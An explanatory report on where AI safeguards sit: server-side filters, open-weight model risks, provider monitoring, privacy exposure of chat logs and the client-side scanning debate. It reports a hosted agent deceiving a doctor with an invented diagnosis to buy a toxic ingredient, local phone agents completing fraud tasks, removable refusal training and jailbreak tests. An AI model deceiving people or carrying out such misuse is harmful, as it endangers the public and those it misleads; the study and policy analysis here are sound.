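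*Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a 2026 blog article, reports findings from Xusheng Li, who reverse-engineered the software. Li found that Paint contacts Microsoft twice. It first sends the prompt to be checked and receives identifiers, one of which it hides in the image's pixels. It later sends Microsoft the finished image and receives a signed credential recording that AI made it. Microsoft's instructions describe the prompt filter and the credential but not the upload or the hidden identifier. They also state that Microsoft doesn't store generated images, which is compatible with receiving one briefly to sign it. Li did not show that Microsoft links the hidden identifier to a person.

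Running the filter on a server instead of the user's computer lets Microsoft change it without waiting for users to install an update, and lets it count one user's attempts. Signing also has to happen on the server, because an owner with full rights to the computer might extract a key stored there and use it to sign anything.

The article's comparison of six companies does not support its conclusion that the whole industry combines local models with remote rules. It lists OpenAI, Google and Adobe as running their models in the cloud. Meta's arrangement varies by product. Apple generates images on the device, but the article found no sign in Apple's public material of a cloud step for each request. Microsoft is the only clear case in the comparison. Google's Chrome is a partial case, since it sends a local model's summary of a suspicious page to a server for the final decision.

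Rules held on a server also apply only to users of a particular app. If Paint rejects a prompt, the user can download an open-weight image model and run it on the same computer.

### Once the weights are public

Once a person has downloaded a model's weights, their requests never leave their computer, so the developer can't check them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. Developers permanently lose these safeguards when they release the weights, because they can't recall copies that others have downloaded and passed on. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter from supporters of open release, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

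A developer can publish a detector alongside the model, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but the model produces the same answers without it. The user's software has to pass each prompt or answer to the detector and act on the result, and whoever sets up that software can leave this step out. Many harmless users will do so to save memory, since a guard model doubled the memory needed in Qualcomm's tests. The developer can require the detector in a licence but has no way to see whether anyone complies.

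### The same phone agent, hosted and local

In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared hosted and local models as agents that operate a real phone. They collected 144 examples of misuse, including fraud, harassment, fake reviews and purchases of dangerous materials, from Chinese regulations and published enforcement cases. They then gave five agents 50 of these tasks in plain language, without disguising them. A person approved every step and blocked the final harmful tap, such as "send".

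| Model | Where it ran | Tasks completed | Tasks refused | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | Provider's servers | 6% | 76% | 204 s | $0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Provider's servers | 86% | 14% | 320 s | $0.22 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | Provider's servers | 78% | 20% | 272 s | $0.04 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | Locally | 96% | 0% | 89 s | Negligible |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Locally | 78% | 0% | 58 s | Negligible |

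A person doing the same tasks by hand took 78 seconds on average. At GUI-Owl's speed, one phone and one consumer graphics card could run 10,000 tasks in about a week. With Gemini, the same 10,000 tasks would cost about $2,150 and take one phone 37 days.

The refusal rates alone are a weak argument for hosting models. Gemini and Seed completed most of the tasks, and only GPT-5.4 refused most of them. In a separate trial, another hosted model, Claude Opus 4.8, invented a diagnosis, persuaded an online doctor to issue a prescription and bought an ingredient for a highly toxic substance. These models are no longer the newest, and 50 tasks is a small sample.

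The bigger difference is who could intervene. According to the study, a person who misuses a hosted model controls only the request, while the provider can inspect the model's inputs and outputs. A provider could notice someone repeatedly posting ticket scams and close the account, though the study measured refusals, not whether any provider did this. A person who runs the weights locally controls the model, its standing instructions and its output, and Sun and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

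Misuse can go unchecked when the user controls the model, even though detecting it isn't hard. When asked whether the misuse tasks were harmful, GUI-Owl correctly identified 68.8 percent of them, but it refused none when told to carry them out. A separate detector with only 0.8 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, flagged all 144 misuse tasks and wrongly flagged 11 percent of 144 harmless ones. Providers of hosted models could add such a check cheaply, at least as a first stage. A fraudster running GUI-Owl at home could also add one, but has no reason to.

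### Companies that host open models

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company rather than running them themselves. The company receives their prompts in readable form, so it can use detectors, keep logs and ban accounts, as the developer of a closed model can.

The largest models need so much memory that users are pushed towards hosting providers. The 397 billion parameters of Qwen3.5-397B, for example, take up about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, while a high-end consumer graphics card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Sun and colleagues used Alibaba's hosted version of this model and ran only the small models locally.

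Users can also run a model on rented cloud servers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on a model that the centre downloaded and ran on cloud servers it controlled. The cloud company in such cases knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it doesn't normally read the prompts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. Those proposals mostly concern customers who train models, a small group with large bills. Checking customers who only run models would involve far more people and many small automated requests.

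Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already have in production, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) removes the controls inside the model, but controls on a hosting platform can remain in place.

Companies that host open-weight models are less able to stop misuse than the developer of a closed model is, because a user banned by one host can move to a less careful one that offers the same model.

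### How durable are safeguards inside the model?

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, and copies of the released weights include this training. But AISI says that refusal training is often easy to reverse with access to the weights, and CAISI says that users who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

Even unaltered models refuse inconsistently. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, including when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten agentic tasks that required it to develop an exploit and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. AISI found that safeguards barely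 hindered its own cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Sun and colleagues found a similar difference between writing about misuse and carrying it out. DeepSeek V3.2 refused so often to help write the details of their misuse examples that 71 of 100 outputs were unusable. The small phone agents, which developers had trained further to operate screens, refused nothing. The researchers suggest that this extra training may have unintentionally weakened the original safeguards.

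They also restored some of the lost caution by strengthening the models' internal signals associated with harm. This raised refusals from zero to between 57 and 65 percent, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than four percentage points. A company hosting these models could apply the change for all its customers, but a local user would have to choose it.

Built-in resistance to prompt injection should last better, because the person running the model wants to keep it. In CAISI's tests, no publicly known injection attack hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than other open models against automated searches for new attacks, though not as long as the closed American models. This resistance may be the only protection available to someone who uses a local agent to sort email, and it requires no monitoring.

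### Checks where the harm would occur

A person who runs a model privately still has to deal with the outside world to defraud or poison anyone. Shops, banks, pharmacies and social networks can check what they receive, whichever model produced it.

The prescription requirement in Sun and colleagues' trial was this kind of check, and it failed because a doctor relied on what the agent wrote. Payment could have been another check, but the researchers had enabled payment without a password. Requiring a password would have hindered an unattended agent by bringing a person back into the process, but it would not have hindered an owner who wanted the purchase to succeed.

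Phone agents are also hard for apps to recognise. Programs that control a web browser leave traces that websites use to detect automation. An agent that taps an ordinary app leaves fewer, and a fake review looks like any other review until the platform compares many of them. Sun and colleagues consider coordinated reviews and fake traffic largely unsolved problems. The platform can at least compare accounts, as a model provider does, and it can see the activity even when it comes from several different models.

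For cyberattacks, the equivalent defence is to fix software quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can reduce this risk by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, even though nobody can ban the users of a downloaded model.

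### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open models determines how much time these other defences have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind closed models. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only public releases, so open models may be further behind the laboratories' unreleased models.

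Other measures give similar or slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap is wider in cyber skills. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the gap is growing again. But AISI had warned that its result didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

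This delay is short given the effort that goes into monitoring. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention of business customers' data with Claude Fable 5. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and by Raschka's measure Ergo matched the general ability that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. An equal score on a general index doesn't mean equal skill at causing harm, but anyone who needs no more than that level of ability can now get it without a provider logging their use.

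### The dispute over release

A developer can't withdraw a model after release, so the decision to publish is its last chance to limit misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes choosing among several tiers of openness based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Some developers already hold models back. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (consensusdrift) quotes a judgement that one Meta model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Governments may also intervene, and some laws place duties on developers who publish weights. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai options for limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, up to barring their public release.

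American companies mostly oppose restrictions. After Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of American models in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed the letter that Nvidia published. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Anthropic says it doesn't want a ban either, but wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. All these companies have money at stake. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

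Privacy and independence are two of the main arguments for open weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a provider or trust the provider's promises about logs. AISI notes that a provider can't change or discontinue a model that users have downloaded. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market.

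Outside researchers, including those who study monitoring, also need open weights. Many of the experiments described earlier, from academic probes to MobileGrail, used open models. If no weights were open, only providers could do research that requires access to a model's activations.

It is less clear whether open models help defenders as much as attackers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that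 a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Anthropic expects the imbalance to be worse in biology, where making a virus could take far less time than developing and distributing a vaccine. It argues that developers should test for this before release instead of assuming the best.

The two sides are often talking about different models. A cassava detector on a phone carries almost none of the risk that worries Anthropic, while a model that can develop exploits or help with a pandemic virus might. Tiered release makes sense because it could leave small specialised models alone and hold back the few that show dangerous skills in tests. It would do little about fraud, though. GUI-Owl, which can run scams, has only about 8 billion parameters and is already public, so stopping those scams is now up to the apps, shops and banks that receive them.

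## What does monitoring at the provider expose about users?

Providers of hosted models usually store users' conversations. Monitoring adds more records, some of which contain guesses about the user rather than anything the user wrote. Running an open-weight model at home leaves no record with a provider.

| Record | What it can reveal | Who may see it besides the provider's safety staff |
|---|---|---|
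| Stored conversation | Everything the user typed, and the answers | Contractors who rate answers, or an employer that manages the account |
| Scores and flags | What a detector suspected, rightly or wrongly | A business customer, if the provider passes on alerts |
| Reviewer's notes | A stranger's judgement of the user's intentions | Police, if the provider refers the case |
| Links between accounts | That two accounts belong to one person | Other providers, if the companies share findings |

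A court order or a break-in could expose any of these. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that independent researchers found several security flaws at the company, which at first dismissed them. Such flaws could put anything OpenAI stores at risk, but they aren't evidence that anyone took users' conversations.

OpenAI also produces "safety summaries", notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI found that the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries therefore probably contain mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

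### Safety review and product work

Safety reviewers read a conversation because it or the account looked suspicious. At OpenAI, they examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. They or their colleagues need to know which account is involved, because they may have to ban it.

Other people read conversations to improve the product. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the answers. One aim was to make the chatbot flatter people less. The contractors don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes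 suggests where the person lives. OpenAI removes personal details with a filter that it says can miss uncommon identifiers.

Safety review exposes fewer people than product review, but it can identify them. Product review usually leaves out users' names, but it exposes people who aren't suspected of anything. Users also have more control over product review. ChatGPT users can turn off the use of their chats for training, and Anthropic's reviewers read chats for this purpose only if the user has opted in. Neither setting exempts users from safety checks.

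Project Lily and safety monitoring both rely on conversations that the provider can read, and users may not know about either. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Project Lily had a different purpose from safety monitoring, however, so it isn't evidence that safety monitoring invades privacy.

### When a court wants the logs

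A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other plaintiffs wanted to search them for evidence of copyright infringement. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers' traffic. The order also covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers with zero data retention.

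OpenAI stored the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. Its duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that on 9 October Judge Ona Wang issued the order lifting this duty. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts.

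In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs were from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They came from users' conversations, although the dispute was about OpenAI's conduct rather than the users'.

Court cases involving users can also expose their conversations. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't present all their evidence in court. In one case, a teenage boy sued social media companies over harm he said their apps had caused him. The companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations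 into the public record, including a question about something his father had said.

In several of these cases the conversations came from the user's own device. A student in Missouri let police search his phone, and they found he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had smashed some cars. A tyre salesman's lawyer offered his client's devices for a search. Moving the safety check from the provider's servers to the phone would not have protected either man, since the app still showed the chat history.

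The provider's terms can also weaken a user's legal position. A financial executive under investigation for fraud asked Claude about possible defences, and prosecutors found the conversations on his devices. A judge ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the conversations. According to NAAG (2026), the association of American state attorneys general, the court reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the executive's own lawyers had not asked him to use it, and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on consumers' data unless they opted out and to disclose it in legal proceedings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI should be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer.

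### Police requests and the provider's own reports

Police can also seek user data from the provider. A court in Maine issued the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620 between the same two periods.

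OpenAI now refers more cases to the police on its own initiative than it receives requests for content. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and its reviewers can refer a case even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company disclosed this total but not which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the number compared with earlier quarters.

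A man in Florida spent months telling ChatGPT how he would rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and local police then discovered that he had been sending her anonymous texts, which were evidence from outside the chatbot that the threat was real. He pleaded guilty to charges including stalking and received eight years' probation.

The other case is in dispute. Brazilian authorities arrested a farmer who, they said, had discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and forbade him to approach the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty. The lawyer also says OpenAI supplied the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which would mean investigators couldn't tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or what he was responding to.

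Reports of child sexual abuse are far more common. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. OpenAI says a report may include information about the user and the victim as well as the illegal material, and that the centre passes reports to the police. One user or image can generate several reports, so the number of people reported is smaller.

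### Marlinspike's case for watching the models

Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messaging app Signal, objects to provider-side monitoring as a whole. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports on his interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published in November. Marlinspike says AI companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers. He calls the result "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history". He also argues that chatbots encourage people to confide in them by seeming private, even though many others may have access to the conversation.

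Marlinspike argues that laboratories should monitor their models instead. They would train narrow models to each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use these to check the general models. He has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs Confer, a chatbot service designed so that only the user can read the chats.

His description of how the monitoring works is broadly right. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, though people read only a small share of their conversations. Providers also search for more than they used to. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators used to look for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI now looks for signs of acute distress in teenagers and may notify their parents. It had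 good reason to add this after users died by suicide. But a government can press a company that is able to search everyone's conversations to look for other things too.

Watching the model is also better when the model causes the harm. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. The company needed to correct the chatbot and had no reason to ban or report Brooks.

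Providers answer that much harm comes from what users do with ordinary output. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes investment scammers who approached American doctors by replying to their social media posts about golf. Helping to write a friendly message about golf shows no bad tendency in a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to a fake think tank run by disguised Russian operators.

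A provider can learn about a user even when the model refuses a request. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports, which revealed a much larger effort to suppress dissent. A monitor that checked only the model's conduct would have recorded a correct refusal without examining the user further.

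Marlinspike's alternative might not give users much more privacy. OpenAI has already used AI judges to look for bad behaviour by its models across millions of conversations, and those judges read the users' words as well as the models'. Laboratories can test a model on invented conversations instead, but those tests would miss problems that develop only over weeks of real use.

His argument is strongest against building files on people. A provider can refuse a request for weapon-making instructions without recording who asked, but to stop a scam or an influence campaign, it usually needs evidence about particular accounts and the links between them. That justifies keeping records on suspicious accounts, but it is a weaker reason to keep everyone's conversations. Providers can reply that investigators often learn only later which old conversations mattered.

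### What a false flag costs

A wrongly flagged user may lose one answer, get a worse one from a weaker model, or lose an account along with the work stored in it. A mistaken police referral can do much more harm. At this scale, even a small error rate affects many people. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users each week, reviewers would receive 9,000 innocent people's conversations. If they misjudged 1 percent of those, 90 people a week would be wrongly penalized. OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter suggest that it applies a much stricter standard before contacting the police, but the total doesn't show how many referrals were mistaken.

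Human review reduces errors only if reviewers have time to read carefully. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. Failures to report users also push companies to report more. OpenAI banned the account of the person later accused of the February 2026 mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but didn't tell the police. Altman later apologised, and the company has since promised to be more proactive.

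OpenAI says it reviews appeals of bans and other enforcement decisions. Its April 2026 description of the process omits how long appeals take and how many succeed. An appeal can restore an account, but it can't undo a referral or 54 days spent in custody. OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, it hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or referrals by country. The share of bans reversed on appeal would be one of the most useful figures to include in the reports, although it wouldn't cover people who never appeal.

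It is hard to tell whether monitoring makes people hold back. Waldvogel and De Vynck cite surveys and company data suggesting that more people are asking chatbots personal questions, but lawyers in the court cases say their clients didn't expect anyone else to read what they typed. People can't hold back because of monitoring they don't know about, so growing use is weak evidence of how they would behave if they understood it. A fair test would be to tell some users exactly who may read their conversations and compare what they ask with what other users ask. The people most worth studying would be those with innocent but embarrassing questions about illness, abuse or violent thoughts, since they have the most to lose by staying silent.

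### Limiting exposure while the provider can still read the data

Short retention reduces what anyone can obtain later. With steady traffic, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days holds a third as much as one that waits 90 days. A court can suspend deletion, as the preservation order did, but the order couldn't bring back conversations that OpenAI had already erased. Short retention also makes investigations harder. Anthropic needed ten days to map the espionage campaign of 2025 after detecting it, so a provider that kept data for only a week would have lost some of the evidence.

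Access logs record which employee opened which conversation, when and for what reason. An employee who looks up a former partner is likely to be caught if someone else checks the logs and the employee can't edit them, but the logs don't prevent the lookup itself.

Separation of duties means that no single person controls all access to user data. For example, a safety reviewer could read a flagged passage under a case number, without the user's name. If the passage looked dangerous, a second employee would have to approve the request to identify the account. Contractors who improve the product would have no access to safety files, and safety reviewers couldn't browse conversations that nothing had flagged. These restrictions slow down urgent cases, so a provider would need a faster route for imminent threats and would have to check afterwards how staff used it.

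Summaries can hide individuals by reporting on groups. An investigator can learn that 400 accounts asked for forged bank messages this week without opening any of their conversations. The protection is weaker when the group is small or the details are unusual. For example, Anthropic's Smart Reports, a management tool rather than a safety tool, gives managers summaries of how a team uses Claude. In a team of three, a manager may be able to work out unaided who asked Claude for help with a resignation letter. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it anonymises the sessions, but that common language models were enough to identify people in an earlier dataset the company had anonymised.

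## What has the dispute over client-side scanning shown?

Most of the public argument about client-side scanning concerns images of child sexual abuse. Many online services search for such images on their own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this, so some governments and child-protection groups want the search to run on the user's device, before encryption. Apple published the first detailed design for such a system in August 2021 but never released it. The objections to Apple's design are a useful test for any plan to monitor AI use on people's own phones and laptops.

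### Apple's plan

Apple wanted to find known abuse images among the photos people upload to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a five-step process for doing this.

1. Fingerprint. Before uploading a photo, the phone would reduce it to a number with a program called NeuralHash. Slightly cropping or resizing the photo, or making it black and white, would not change the number.
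2. Hidden comparison. The phone would hold a scrambled list of the fingerprints of known abuse images. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would compare the photo with the list without revealing the result to the phone or its owner.
3. Voucher. The phone would upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" that contained the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo.
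4. Threshold. Each match would give Apple one share of a decryption key, and Apple would need about 30 shares to rebuild the key. Below that number it could not open any voucher or even count the matches, because phones would also send fake vouchers.
5. Review and report. An Apple employee would look at the low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house.

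The threshold was there to prevent false accusations. In Apple's tests, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 of 100 million ordinary photos. To be cautious, Apple (2021) assumed a rate about 33 times worse, one in a million. A person with 100,000 photos would then have an average of λ = 0.1 false matches, and about a 10 percent chance of at least one. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 is roughly

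*e*^(−λ) × λ³⁰ / 30! ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³,

which is far below Apple's target of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion. Errors among one person's photos may not be independent, since people take many similar pictures, but the margin is enormous.

Apple also tried to protect the list. It would include a fingerprint only if child-protection organisations under at least two governments had supplied it. The list would be part of the operating system and identical for every user, so that Apple couldn't send a special version to a dissident's phone.

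### Why Apple dropped it

Apple postponed the launch after outsiders found weaknesses in NeuralHash, and abandoned the plan in late 2022. At the time, Apple said only that "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," according to Cult of Mac. It gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after the child-safety group Heat Initiative asked it to revive the plan. The group argued that the system would have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud, and that removing such images also protects the victims' privacy.

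Apple (2023) replied that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. It argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings. It also expected that a tool built for one kind of image would create demand to search messages, video and audio, and that other governments would ask for searches too. Apple noted that scanning on other platforms had led to accusations against people who had shared innocent pictures of their babies.

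Apple cites no new test results in its letter, and most of these dangers were already known in 2021. The company also sells its products partly on privacy. But it kept Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images, and has since turned it on by default for child accounts and extended it to video. Apple had announced this feature and the photo scanner on the same day, and both ran on the device, but only the abandoned scanner could lead to a report to the authorities.

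### The abuse that encryption hides

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) makes the most detailed case for scanning. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. They wrote that the paper was not government policy.

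In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearing house and passed 20,038 of them to local police. That year more than 6,500 people were arrested or attended police interviews voluntarily over child abuse offences, and the authorities protected more than 8,700 children. Encryption removes the server-side checks that produce many such reports. Levy and Robinson argue that analysing only who contacts whom can't replace those checks, because police need to see the illegal content to justify a search or an arrest, and an unexplained score from an AI system isn't enough.

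These figures show that the problem is serious, but not how much of it a scanner on the phone would catch. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that they can't link individual reports to convictions. Apple's design would have missed a great deal, because it looked only for copies of known still images. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that most abuse material had been video for some years. The design would also have missed new images and conversations in which an adult grooms a child.

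### Four objections and the replies

Abelson and colleagues, fourteen specialists in computer security and cryptography, object first that governments can widen the list, because only a policy decision limits a scanner to child abuse material. Their example is Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Apple's rule about two governments would not stop two allies from submitting the same image, and Apple has given in to China and Russia on other matters.

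Levy and Robinson reply that child-protection organisations could agree on one list and use cryptography to prove what it contains. That would make it harder to add an image secretly, but a parliament could still widen the list openly, and in a country with weak courts a government could simply order the change. The objection therefore still holds, though the danger varies greatly between countries.

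Users also can't inspect the list. Possessing the images is illegal, so almost nobody outside a few organisations can check what the fingerprints represent. Apple planned to publish a single code for the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their phones. Auditors could then confirm that the list contained only entries that both organisations had supplied, but not that every entry showed abuse. In its analysis, Apple assumed that a wrong image might get in, by mistake or under pressure, and relied on its reviewers to notice. A reviewer would surely recognise a photo of a protest, but a government that wanted the photo on the list could also pressure Apple.

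The third objection is that even a low false-positive rate produces millions of false alarms on services that carry billions of messages a day. This argument is weak against Apple's design, with its threshold of 30 and measured error rate of 3 in 100 million, but much stronger against scanning text. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to search for drugs and guns. Scanning everyone's phones for those words would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

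Someone could also create false matches deliberately to get an innocent person investigated. Within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code, people had made harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of other images. Levy and Robinson answer that several people would check a match before it reached the police. Apple also planned a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers. These precautions would probably prevent most wrongful reports, but they would require strangers to look at the victim's pictures.

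Finally, a scanner adds a new weakness to every device that has it. A flaw in Green Dam let any website its users visited take over their computers. The danger depends on how much of the device the scanner can access, and Abelson and colleagues concede that a disaster like Green Dam was much less likely with Apple's scanner, which did not have unrestricted access to the phone. The owner of a device may also tamper with a scanner, as described earlier. Levy and Robinson consider this a problem when offenders exchange images, but not when the scanner protects a child, who has no reason to disable it.

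### What European law allows

The EU's privacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages, so a provider that wants to search them for abuse needs an exemption. The EU created a temporary one in 2021 and in 2024 extended it to 3 April 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, members voted on 11 March, by 458 to 103 with 63 abstentions, to extend it again until August 2027. They wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Talks with the Council, which represents national governments, then failed. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, and the exemption lapsed.

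The exemption returned in July. On 9 July, 314 members of the European Parliament voted to reject a new version and 276 voted against rejecting it, but CyberInsider (2026) reports that rejection required 361 votes. CADE's *European Parliament supports narrower ePrivacy derogation for detecting child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that Parliament did amend the text to exclude encrypted communications. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council approved the law on 24 July and it entered into force on 31 July. It is valid until 3 April 2028. Providers may therefore choose to search unencrypted messages, but the exemption gives them no basis for scanning encrypted ones on the device.

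The EU is also negotiating a permanent law. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, Parliament rejected this, and the national governments did too after years of argument. The remaining dispute is mainly about whom providers may scan, and for what. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reported that a round of talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats. Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular users, only with a judge's approval, and only for known material.

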